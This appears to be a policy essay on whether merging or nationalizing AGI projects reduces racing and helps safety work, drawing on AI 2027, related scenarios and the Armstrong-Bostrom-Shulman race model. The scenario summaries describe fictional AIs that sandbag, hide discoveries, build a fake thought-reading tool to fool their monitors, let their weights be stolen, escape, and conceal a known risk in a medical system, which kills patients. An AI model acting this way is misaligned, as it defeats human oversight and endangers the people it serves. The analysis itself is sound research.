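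They compare this with three other futures. Light-Touch resembles the world of 2025, with company executives in charge and little government intervention. In Threat of Sabotage, great powers keep AI progress slow by threatening to disrupt any project that gets too far ahead. In Off Switch and Halt, which they favour, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually stop it. They rate four risks in each future. One of these is "bad lock-in", in which harmful conditions become permanent, for example under a stable world dictatorship.

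| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

A national project leaves the risk of losing control as high as under Light-Touch, and it makes war and bad lock-in more likely. But it reduces misuse, because fewer people can get hold of dangerous models.

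Barnett and Scher see advantages in centralizing. Pooling researchers and computers could lengthen the American lead and put the project under less time pressure. It would also be easier to slow down later if fewer developers had to agree. But the project they describe is meant to win the race, so its leaders would be tempted to use any extra lead to go faster. Centralizing could end the race between American companies, but it would also alarm other countries and could make the race between states worse. China might race harder or threaten sabotage, whereas it would have less reason to do either if American companies appeared to be carrying on as usual.

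Haste also affects the first step of safety diligence, which is finding warning signs. Barnett and Scher argue that people have to move slowly to notice problems and to solve them, so a racing project will solve only the easiest ones. Among the ways a national project might fail, they include developers rushing and getting alignment wrong even though it turns out to be easy.

Their most important assumption is that the safety problems could take years or decades to solve, far longer than any lead the United States is likely to have. A merger that turned a two-month lead into a one-year lead could prevent a disaster if a solution needs eight months of careful work, but if it needs twenty years of research, neither the longer lead nor who commands the project would matter much. Three levels of risk are also too coarse to show a moderate improvement, since a fall in the chance of losing control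 from 90 to 60 per cent might leave the rating at "High". Someone who thinks alignment is only moderately difficult could accept nearly everything in their description of a national project and still expect centralizing to help.

Modelling an AGI project on the Apollo moon program instead of the Manhattan Project would not answer their objection. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer Apollo because it drew on the whole of society. An AGI project modelled on it might be more open, but Apollo was also a race, and Barnett and Scher put it in the same category as the Manhattan Project. Each cost about half a per cent of national income a year at its peak, and each was largely an attempt to gain or display dominance over other nations.

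Barnett and Scher would like a national project, if there is one, to recognise that its strategy is too dangerous and start enforcing a worldwide halt instead. It would need to know in advance which warning signs should trigger the change and who has the authority to order it. The people in charge might also have to give up power, which would be hard for the winners of a race. Barnett and Scher suggest that cautious leaders, civilian advisers, public input and even bureaucracy could make a project less eager to race.

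### Three American companies a month apart

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one dominant American company racing against China. The AI Futures Project later published a variation with three strong American companies, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In it, OpenBrain starts 2027 one month ahead of NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. The best Chinese company is more than six months behind until it steals one of OpenBrain's models.

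The White House responds to the theft by putting military and intelligence staff on the security teams of all three companies and adding security terms to their contracts, but it does not merge the companies. They comply and keep racing, because any company that slowed down would lose to the other two.

The race soon affects their safety work. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph let their models reason in a form that humans cannot read, which makes the models more capable but harder to monitor. Elaris tries this too, finds that it hides bad behaviour, and goes back to readable text. A few months later, Elaris has fallen so far behind that it returns to the unreadable form, which NeuroMorph's research has by then made safer. NeuroMorph retrains a model that has been misbehaving and cannot rule out that the misbehaviour has only become subtler. It starts using the model inside the company anyway because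 OpenBrain is pulling ahead.

Competition also brings some of the danger into public view. The companies need money, so they release powerful models early. One hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medicine. The model removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find that the model had detected the risk but did not report it. The company withdraws the model and raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4 to 9 per cent. Elaris devotes 7 per cent and OpenBrain 3 per cent. Congress requires companies to submit their leading models for government testing.

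OpenBrain's next model, Agent-4, secretly works against its developers. It handles much of the company's cybersecurity and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, so the extra security staff are little help. Researchers at OpenBrain write a memo about the warning signs, and someone leaks it to the press. Elaris and NeuroMorph then merge voluntarily. The president orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model to test each other. The results are ambiguous, but he has Agent-4 shut down as "more likely than not to be misaligned".

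The government takes control of development only after this. Fearing that China has moved ahead, the president uses the Defense Production Act to transfer most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. A committee of officials and company leaders takes over national security decisions, and 20 per cent of the merged company's computing power goes to alignment and control. The outcome is still poor. Agent-4, which has already escaped, and a Chinese AI eventually win control of three-quarters of outer space.

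In his commentary, the AI Futures Project scenario's author accepts that racing leads companies to spend less on alignment, but he thinks early release helps safety by showing the public what AI can do and bringing more scrutiny. Having several companies also raises the chance that at least one builds an aligned model. In his story, Elaris has mostly done so before the government takes over, so the government can choose the safer model. Merging the three companies in January would have removed the pressure that made them cut corners, but it might also have eliminated the rival model that tested Agent-4 and then replaced it.

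The scenario's assumptions favour this result. Its author gave racing little weight because the leading company in *AI 2027* already used only 3 per cent of its computing power for alignment, so competition could not reduce that share by much. A company that began at 15 per cent could have cut more. He also assumed that alignment is somewhat easier and the government somewhat more competent than in the earlier scenario. In a comment published with the scenario, Kokotajlo liked the story but found events a bit too fast and too optimistic.

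The dates are probably too early as well. In 2025 the *AI 2027* team considered 2027 the single most likely year for superhuman AI, though their median estimates were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and a July update raised this to about 75 per cent. The three-company story keeps the 2027 date because its author wanted to change fewer things at once, and he expects much the same dynamics in 2030 or 2035.

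### The scenarios compared

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank CFG, describes two scenarios in which AI is decentralised and there is no small group of leaders for a government to merge. In "A bright winter", progress is slower, many people have access to AI and society becomes more resilient. In "Decentralised mayhem", open systems spread out of control and fuel cyberattacks. A state project that combined the biggest companies would miss much of the development in either scenario. But one of CFG's starting assumptions, that AI agents will struggle with complex tasks of many steps, already looks doubtful because AI writes nearly all the code at the leading laboratories.

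The other scenarios differ mainly in which race continues after the state steps in.

| Scenario | Who races | Form of state control | What happens to safety diligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Project (Situational Awareness) | The US and its allies against China, after American companies merge | A joint venture that is private in part but works as a state project | One chain of command weighs the warning signs; it can afford to delay only if its lead is long and secure |
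| Private supply (Tabarrok) | Companies, with governments as customers | Secrecy around military uses only | Companies keep responsibility for checks and still compete |
| US National Project (Barnett and Scher) | The US against China | Growing control, perhaps with a single merged developer | Haste makes problems harder to notice, and the risk of losing control stays high |
| Light-Touch (Barnett and Scher) | Companies, with foreign states trying to steal their work | Little, apart from possible security rules | Executives decide under competitive pressure |
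| Threat of Sabotage (Barnett and Scher) | States that hold each other back | Varies by country | Slower progress leaves more time for checks, as long as the threats work |
| *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | One dominant US company against China | A joint committee of officials and company leaders | One ending slows down to deal with a warning sign; the other keeps racing |
| Three companies (AI Futures Project) | Three US companies, then increasingly the US against China | Security staff at first; later a forced transfer of computing power and a joint committee | Competition weakens it; deaths and a leaked memo then lead to a shutdown and more safety work |

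## How AI 2027 puts one company under government control

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, tells a single story up to October 2027 and then gives it two endings. By then, the US government helps run the leading AI company, the fictional OpenBrain. The company's researchers have found warning signs in its newest model. In one ending, the project keeps using the model, and by 2030 AI has killed almost everyone. In the other, the project investigates, shuts the model down and builds a safer one.

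The authors wrote by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they threw away many drafts. They finished the racing ending first because they found it most plausible, then wrote the other to show how things might go better from the same starting point. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that on the big questions, including misalignment and government involvement, they tried to write what they thought most likely. They included many of the details only because a story needs them.

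Even a carefully written scenario like AI 2027 shows what its writers assume and is not evidence about what a real project would do. When the interviewer asked how the team had decided that the AI would be misaligned, Lifland said this was probably just their median view when they started, and that he was confused about the chances of alignment going well. Readers can still check whether the steps follow from one another and which ones the outcome depends on.

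### Control by contract

The government begins to gain control of OpenBrain in late 2026, when the Department of Defense hires the company under an ordinary contract for cybersecurity, data analysis and research. The department gains most of its later powers over the company by adding terms to that contract.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain voluntarily shows government officials Agent-2, a model almost as good at hacking as the best humans, in February 2027. The company wants to stay on good terms with the White House because it thinks Congress and the courts are too slow to stop it, but the White House could. The White House could also help it, for example by slowing down its competitors. Someone in the government brings up nationalization, others call it premature, and a staffer drafts a memo with options from business as usual to a full takeover. Advisers from the tech industry warn the president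 that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he settles for extra security requirements in OpenBrain's contract.

Tighter security requirements for OpenBrain come too late to stop China from stealing the weights of its Agent-2 model. The White House then adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team, whose first priority is to prevent another theft.

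Very few people know what Agent-2 can do. AI 2027 puts the number at 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 officials, with several Chinese spies in the project. Of the staff, 140 work on making the models more capable, 25 on security, monitoring and control, 15 on managing dangerous capabilities and 10 on alignment, and 10 are executives. Of the officials, 15 come from the White House, 10 each from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the federal cybersecurity agency, and 5 from the AI Safety Institute, the testing body now called CAISI. So 15 of the 250 are there mainly to focus on alignment or AI safety in general. The five from the institute have no visible part in the story after February.

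From May, the contract requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to have a security clearance. Most employees get one quickly. But some foreigners, some people with suspect political views and some who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs or their access, the last group because they might become whistleblowers. Losing them reduces OpenBrain's output only a little, since AI already does most of the work. It probably reduces safety diligence more, because it removes the people most inclined to look for warning signs and raise concerns about them. The clearances also fail to remove the last Chinese spy, whom the government catches only in August, by wiretapping employees.

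In AI 2027, Britain's AI Safety Institute also cannot check the models that OpenBrain keeps for its own research. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with the institute before deployment, but it counts only release outside the company as deployment.

By August the president wonders whether the AIs are on America's side. OpenBrain tells him that it has tested them extensively and that they are fully obedient, and he has nobody independent to ask. A small group of officials plans for an AI that goes rogue, and agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for the data centres. The intelligence agencies mainly fear that such an AI would escape and ally with a foreign enemy. The misaligned model in the story does neither. Lifland told AXRP that it is in a much stronger position inside the company, which has the computing power and influence with the government.

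In the first eight months of 2027, nearly everything the government asks of OpenBrain concerns security. Officials learn more about what the models can do and make them harder to steal, but they do almost nothing to help the company find or judge warning signs.

AI 2027 also assumes that the company would not resist government control. OpenBrain accepts each new term because it wants the president's goodwill, whereas Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026 and fought the government in court.

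### The leak comes before the oversight

OpenBrain's next model, Agent-4, comes under suspicion in September. Agent-3, an older model that helps monitor it, finds that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when random noise disturbs its workings. Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been doing the work badly on purpose and that the noise disrupted this effort. Tools that scan the model's internal activity for particular topics detect thoughts of deception and AI takeover during tasks that give no reason for them, though these tools also raise false alarms. Any one of these findings could be a quirk, but together they are strong grounds for suspicion without being proof.

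The alignment researchers write an internal memo. The safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 until more tests are done, and to have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but they keep using Agent-4 because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the Chinese project, is only two months behind.

In October someone leaks the memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign allies, who had seen only obsolete models, demand a pause. The White House expands the contract again to create an Oversight Committee of government employees and company leaders, who manage OpenBrain jointly. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest.

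Fifty officials have been in the inner circle since January, but the government gets involved in OpenBrain's safety decisions only after the public finds out through a leaked memo. The White House was already uneasy about the speed of progress, and it also worries about job losses and how powerful OpenBrain has become, so it might eventually have set up a committee without the leak. But by this point Agent-4 is making a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week, and a delay of a month or two could have been fatal.

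The government had also tried to prevent such leaks. If the security clearances in May had removed every potential whistleblower, as officials intended, the public would not have seen the memo, and the committee would not have been created until some other scandal prompted it. AI 2027 doesn't dwell on this, but in its scenario the state oversees safety partly because its security policy failed.

### One committee, two votes

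The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. Other researchers and some executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive. They say a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotages the Chinese project, probably by military strikes, or negotiates a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which OpenBrain gives Agent-4 extra safety training and monitors it better but continues at almost full speed.

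The committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model in one ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the other. If the same ten people vote each time, only two need to change sides to produce the other result. A rule requiring seven votes to continue would have reversed the first result. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment, but the same backlash and fears precede the vote to continue. According to the summary on the AI 2027 website, the company leaders and senior defence officials who decide also have a personal reason to continue, since they stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down.

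State control cannot explain why the two endings differ, because the committee exists in both. AI 2027 has no third ending without a committee, so it can't show whether joint control made a slowdown more likely than leaving the decision to OpenBrain's chief executive would have. It may have, because he favoured pressing on and the committee at least let the worried researchers make their case to some people who did not work for him.

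After the vote to continue, OpenBrain edits the document that sets out how its models should behave and retrains Agent-4 a little with a new technique. Agent-4 only becomes more cautious, but the warning signs disappear, and OpenBrain's leaders are easily convinced that they have fixed the problem. The people judging whether the fix worked are the ones who wanted to continue. OpenBrain keeps ignoring the alignment team's urgent memos.

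Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 can predict which evidence would make the committee stop, and it makes sure that none appears. It builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gives correct results in every test case but reports Agent-5's own thoughts as harmless. The committee is easy to persuade because it had already decided that things were probably fine. When China's leader, frightened by what his own experts tell him, offers large concessions in return for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them. Under joint control, Agent-5 has to convince only a small group, and the government officials in it want to beat China as much as the company does.

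The vote to slow down has modest effects at first. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running but locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of the model had been communicating. The copies now have to send each other messages in English, which weaker models can read and check for lies. OpenBrain then quickly vets and brings in several dozen leading alignment researchers from outside, although its vetting in May had kept safety-minded people out. It previously had about ten people with real experience of the problem, so the newcomers multiply its expertise by five. They also make groupthink less likely.

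The enlarged team takes saved copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolates them and asks each one the same questions about its past research. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict each other. With the help of a lie detector trained on Agent-4's earlier lies, the team works out that Agent-4 had largely discovered how to read the inner workings of AI models, and was hiding this so that it could shape the next model to its own ends. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down only after this discovery. AI 2027 says the evidence was enough for the company's leaders and would have been "far more than enough for most people".

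Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English that people can follow. This makes it much less useful than Agent-4, speeding up AI research about 20-fold rather than 70-fold. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but the researchers can see how, and they use what they learn to train an aligned model.

The outside researchers are the clearest practical difference between the endings, and AI 2027 is optimistic about what they can achieve. The investigation takes only weeks, and humans can understand what Agent-4 was hiding. In a note to the September chapter, AI 2027 also calls it very plausible that nobody would catch a model scheming like this, in which case the committee would have had nothing to vote on.

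### The merger wins back lost time

OpenBrain loses its two-month lead by slowing down. It spends October training a weaker model than the one it had in September, and by December DeepCent has caught up.

The president responds in November by using the Defense Production Act (DPA) to effectively shut down the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American rivals and have them sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for DeepCent. The rivals agree in return for token payments, positions in the merged project for their leaders and much of their staff, and a share in running it. AI 2027 says that forcing the companies to merge would be a political and legal nightmare, so the merger in its scenario depends on their agreement as much as on the law.

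OpenBrain votes to slow down, brings in the outsiders and shuts off Agent-4 while its American rivals are still independent, so consolidation doesn't cause the pause. Nobody mentions a merger in the October debate, although the White House had drawn up the plan in August in case America's lead came under threat. This suggests that the prospect of a merger didn't influence the decision either, though it might have made stopping easier for a committee that expected to win back lost time.

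The merger probably helps the safety work that follows. With five times DeepCent's computing power, OpenBrain is better able to accept a model that is slower but easier to read. Hundreds more alignment researchers have joined by January 2028, some presumably from the merged companies. AI 2027 suggests that the new method might devote 40 per cent of the computing budget to alignment training, compared with 1 per cent before.

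In February, Safer-3, the third model in the new series, sets out the president's options, including a deal with China that would leave more time for caution. He consults the committee and chooses to keep racing. By April the alignment team is looking at Safer-4, a superintelligent model. Its safety case, the structured argument that it is safe enough to use, seems sound, but AIs wrote most of it. Some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind.

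The committee faced much the same choice in October, when the evidence against the model was stronger. The project is now far larger, has absorbed its domestic competitors and answers to the president, but it still can't spare the time. Safer-4 happens to be aligned, so the decision does no harm.

In AI 2027, the people who govern the merged project can monitor each other more closely than the public can monitor them. Five to ten executives and a similar number of officials, including the president, must all approve any change to the models' guiding document. They can all read each other's conversations with the models, because some of them have daydreamed about taking over the world. Voters learn little about the project. When OpenBrain releases a version of Safer-4 in May, it secretly instructs the model to make the public feel better about AI.

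### China centralizes first

The Chinese government takes control of its AI companies more than a year before the Oversight Committee exists. In mid-2026 it starts to nationalize AI research, at first by making companies share information. Over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, with a guarded data centre and living quarters beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. By August 2027 almost all of China's AI computing power goes to this collective.

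Centralizing makes China's project somewhat more secure. The United States retaliates for the theft of Agent-2 with cyberattacks, but these do little immediate damage because the project has already cut its main site off from outside networks. But DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's computing power and is behind, so it has no lead to use for an investigation.

In the slowdown ending, DeepCent hears about Agent-4 and suspects by January 2028 that its own model has the same fault. Stopping would leave it further behind, so it looks for a quick fix that barely reduces performance. Hundreds of experts claim to have one. AI 2027 describes alignment as a young field with no agreed standards, where someone can be found to vouch for almost any method. The Chinese leadership gives in to wishful thinking and orders DeepCent to use such a fix. DeepCent, which has even less alignment expertise than OpenBrain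 had the previous August, picks one that looks good to everyone in the room but doesn't work.

American diplomats warn in June that the next model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned too, and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse, but they agree to run American-designed tests on their own machines, using older models. The tests find nothing wrong. The Americans then ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at the data centres where the tests ran. The next month, DeepCent-2 secretly betrays its own government in exchange for a share of the resources in space.

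DeepCent and the racing version of OpenBrain make the same mistake. Insiders who are short of time choose a quick fix and assume it worked when they see no further warning signs. The American government shares control of its project and the Chinese government has complete control of its own, but neither gains the time or independent expertise that the successful investigation depends on. China's case in the racing ending makes central control look better, because Chinese safety researchers get their warning to the top and the General Secretary is frightened enough to offer a pause. But he cannot safely act alone, and the Americans turn him down.

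AI 2027 assumes that DeepCent is weak in alignment expertise, so DeepCent's failure in the scenario does not show that Chinese state control would work out this way.

### What the authors have said since

Kokotajlo and colleagues note at the branching point that they are not recommending the slowdown ending. They think slowing down is better than racing, but they don't endorse many of the other choices in either ending. Lifland told AXRP that "we barely got by" in the published ending. He said they had tried for some time to write a happy ending that would hold up even if alignment took more than two or three months, but could not find political assumptions that seemed realistic.

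Kokotajlo was blunter in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, calling the last-minute pause a "terrifying path" that nobody should aim for. He wanted governments to reach an agreement that each side could verify, and companies to be much more open.

The AI 2027 team has also changed its mind about OpenBrain's dominance. When the team began writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and they assumed that one company would stay ahead. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely. He thinks closer rivals could let the public see more but also race harder, as in the three-company story. Much would then depend on which company the government favoured, because he thinks a favourite could probably crush its competitors even if their models were nearly as good.

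Kokotajlo and Lifland have also moved their AGI forecasts later. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 when the scenario came out to about 2030 by January 2026, when Lifland's was about 2035. Later dates would give a government more time to build its own expertise before it had to vote on anything.

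AI Futures Project published its actual recommendation, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, called it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Their agreement provides the time for safety work, so that time doesn't depend on one project's lead or on a close vote. The plan also includes measures to let people outside the companies understand how AIs are trained. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the plan, welcomes that aim.

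A reader who commented on the announcement pointed out that the plan doesn't consider the US government taking over the AI companies. The reader thought there were strong political motives for a takeover, since AI companies are unpopular, candidates would compete to offer the most drastic proposal, and a government that feared superintelligence enough to make a deal with China would be unlikely to leave it to private companies. The objection has some merit, because in 2025 the same team had treated growing government involvement as the most likely outcome. A plan that begins with decisive action by the US government should explain who would be running the companies by then.

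## Whether merging projects reduces the pressure to skip safety work

The merger in *AI 2027* comes too late to show whether merging makes a developer more careful, but people who favour merging AGI projects think it does. Their argument has four premises:

1. A merger removes the domestic rivals that a careful developer has to worry about.
2. Pooling the companies' computing power lengthens the country's lead over foreign rivals.
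3. A longer lead gives the project time to stop and investigate a warning sign.
4. The project spends that time on safety.

A longer lead gives more time almost by definition, but each of the other premises could be false. Hadshar and Davidson examine most of them in Forethought's research note on merging, published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025. They call the note rough and are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

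### Rivals at home

Merging the leading companies ends domestic competition only if nobody replaces them. Forethought points out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. Investors would then have a reason to fund a newcomer soon after the merger, and researchers who disliked the merged project could join it. A government could keep newcomers out by controlling who gets enough chips to compete, as the president does in *AI 2027*. A privately merged company would not have that power, and antitrust law would make it hard to form a monopoly in the first place.

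Rivalry could also continue inside a merged project. Suppose it has two teams from companies that used to compete, and each hopes its own design will become the next big model. If one team stops for four months to investigate a warning sign, the other may get its computing power, so the first team has a reason to decide that the sign was only a bug. This rivalry should still be milder than the one between the companies, because the losing team's members keep their salaries and both teams have a boss who can stop them at the same time.

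Competition between companies also has some benefits for safety. Companies may examine each other's systems or publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer, but customers often can't. A hospital notices when its software keeps crashing, but it has no way to know whether a model behaves well only during tests. Competition for customers probably makes models more reliable but gives no one much reason to look for hidden aims.

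The gain from merging also depends on what the government would do if the projects stayed separate. If every company had to pass the same checks before training a much stronger model, a company would lose less by being careful. Forethought suggests that a central body could approve such training. Under rules like these, merging would still reduce domestic racing, but perhaps not by much.

### A model of the race

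*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how the number of competitors could affect safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

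When μ is large, the race depends mostly on skill. When μ is small, a team can win by skipping precautions.

The teams also differ from a single cautious planner in that they mind losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

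Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

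Armstrong and colleagues also work out the risk when teams know more:

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster when μ is low | Risk of disaster when μ is high |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0 |
| Only its own capability | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), if μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Every team's capability | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), if μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

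As an illustration, imagine four American companies and one Chinese company, with e = 1 and μ = 2. If the American companies merge, five teams become two, and the formulas give these risks:

| What each team knows | Five teams | Two teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

The merger cuts the risk in every row. Nobody knows the real values of e and μ, so the exact percentages mean little, but the direction of the change supports merging. However, when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make the race safer. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is about 1.3 per cent for five teams and 3 per cent for two. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

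The model assumes that a merged team is no more capable than any of the original companies, although a real merger could pool their computing power. It also gives every pair of teams the same enmity. American companies probably mind losing to each other less than the US government minds losing to China, so a merger would leave the most hostile pair of competitors facing each other. In the simplest version of the model, where teams know nothing, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. Merging five teams into two would therefore bring no benefit if it raised the typical enmity from 0.4 to 1.

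### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its margin over the second-placed team, Δ. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to set its safety level more than Δ below the leader's. It will do this only if winning with so few precautions is worth more to it than letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without making it worthwhile for the second team to compete. A leader with a large margin can be very careful, but if everyone can see that two teams are close, both cut their precautions heavily.

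The illustration with two teams suggests that secrecy could lower the risk, since hiding each team's progress from the other reduces it from 42 to 33 per cent. A state project that classified its results might have a similar effect. But it would still know its own progress, so it could not reach the much safer case in which no team knows even its own.

Secrecy can also raise the risk in the model. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is about 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent when both teams' capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. The teams in the model also know the range of their rivals' capabilities, whereas a real government has to guess. If it assumed the worst about a project it could not see, it might race against a rival that was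 far behind.

### The lead over China

If pooled computing power sped up American development, the longer lead could reduce racing later. But Forethought lists several things that could offset this benefit. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas. China might respond by merging its own projects or trying to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

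A merger could shorten the American lead over China. Suppose, purely for illustration, that without a merger the leading American company would build superhuman AI at month 12 and China would at month 18. With a merger, the Americans finish at month 10, but the merger alarms China, which pools its own resources and finishes at month 14. The American lead falls from six months to four.

Even so, the merger might give the Americans more time for safety checks. Before the merger, the leading company also had to worry about American rivals. Suppose the closest rival would have been ready at month 13.

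| Arrangement | US leader ready | Nearest competitor ready | Longest delay before someone overtakes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate US companies, no common rule | Month 12 | Month 13 (US company) | 1 month |
| Separate US companies that must all pause together | Month 12 | Month 18 (China) | 6 months |
| Merger, no reaction from China | Month 10 | Month 18 (China) | 8 months |
| Merger, China speeds up | Month 10 | Month 14 (China) | 4 months |

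The merged project could complete a four-month investigation, which the separate company could not do without losing its place. A rule that made every American company pause would give them even more time, if it worked and did not alarm China. Merging is better than such a rule only if China speeds up by less than the two months the Americans gain.

If the merged project uses its whole lead, it finishes at month 14. The separate company could have delayed until month 13, so merging gives the world only one extra month before superhuman AI arrives. The benefit may be larger than one month suggests, because the merged project would spend four months examining the dangerous model itself, and research on earlier, weaker models might miss problems that appear only in the final one.

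China could centralize further than it has. The *AI 2027* scenario has Beijing begin nationalizing AI research in mid-2026. In fact, the Chinese government was still steering several competing companies at that time, according to The Cairo Review. An American merger could therefore provoke China into merging its own projects, and Beijing's existing influence over computing power might let it move faster than Washington. But Forethought notes that China may not have enough chips to keep up, however well it organizes them.

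Forethought is less sure about China's reaction than its conclusion might suggest. In its detailed discussion, Forethought calls the effect on racing between the two countries unclear, but its best guess is that racing would probably intensify, because China would speed up and try harder to steal model weights. This prediction about how one government would interpret another's actions is untested, since no country has yet merged its leading AI companies.

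### Whether leaders would use a longer lead

A government is responsible for everyone in the country, while a company's owners can lose no more than they have invested. This gives a government an additional reason to use a lead over its rivals to do safety work.

But the project's leaders would also have to justify a pause. Forethought warns that if a government centralizes AI development in order to beat China, stopping at the crucial moment may become politically harder, even with a longer lead. For example, officials might tell Congress that they need vast sums because every month counts, then say a year later that they want to stop for four months because of some odd test results. The congressional commission's 2024 proposal explicitly called for a program to race, and the director of such a program would find it hard to call a long delay a success.

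The leaders would also be unsure how long their lead was. If intelligence agencies estimated that China was between one and seven months behind, a cautious official might act as if the lead was only one month. The project could then do very little extra safety work, even if the average estimate of its lead was four months.

If the government wanted to use the project's lead for safety work, it could commit to that when it founded the project. For example, it could require an investigation after certain warning signs and decide in advance how much delay it would accept. Without such a commitment, the argument for merging depends on leaders choosing caution when they are closest to winning.

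### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a comfortable lead could itself be dangerous. They accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival.

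On these assumptions, China would have reason to attack an American project before it finished, because a superintelligence that could disable China's nuclear weapons would leave China at the mercy of the United States. China might judge that a limited attack on data centres, perhaps using cyberweapons, was less risky than waiting.

The United States could avoid this danger if China did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then China would not be racing, and the main reason for the American project would disappear. The United States could instead try to hide its progress, but the enormous data centres involved would make that hard. The remaining possibility is that China thinks its chance of winning is good enough that it does not need to risk a war. The race must then be close, which leaves no spare time for safety.

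A merger might not buy time for safety work, because a long lead might invite an attack and a short one leaves no time to investigate a warning sign. China keeps up if it can steal the project's work, and has more reason to use force if it can't.

Katzke and Futerman add that racing for military advantage makes a loss of control more likely. To gain a decisive advantage over every other army and AI project, a system would probably have to improve extremely fast. Methods for controlling one version might then fail on the next before researchers could develop new ones. Even a superintelligence that stayed under control would give a few people enormous power over their own country, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

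They conclude that the two countries face what game theorists call a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which does not fit their own description.)

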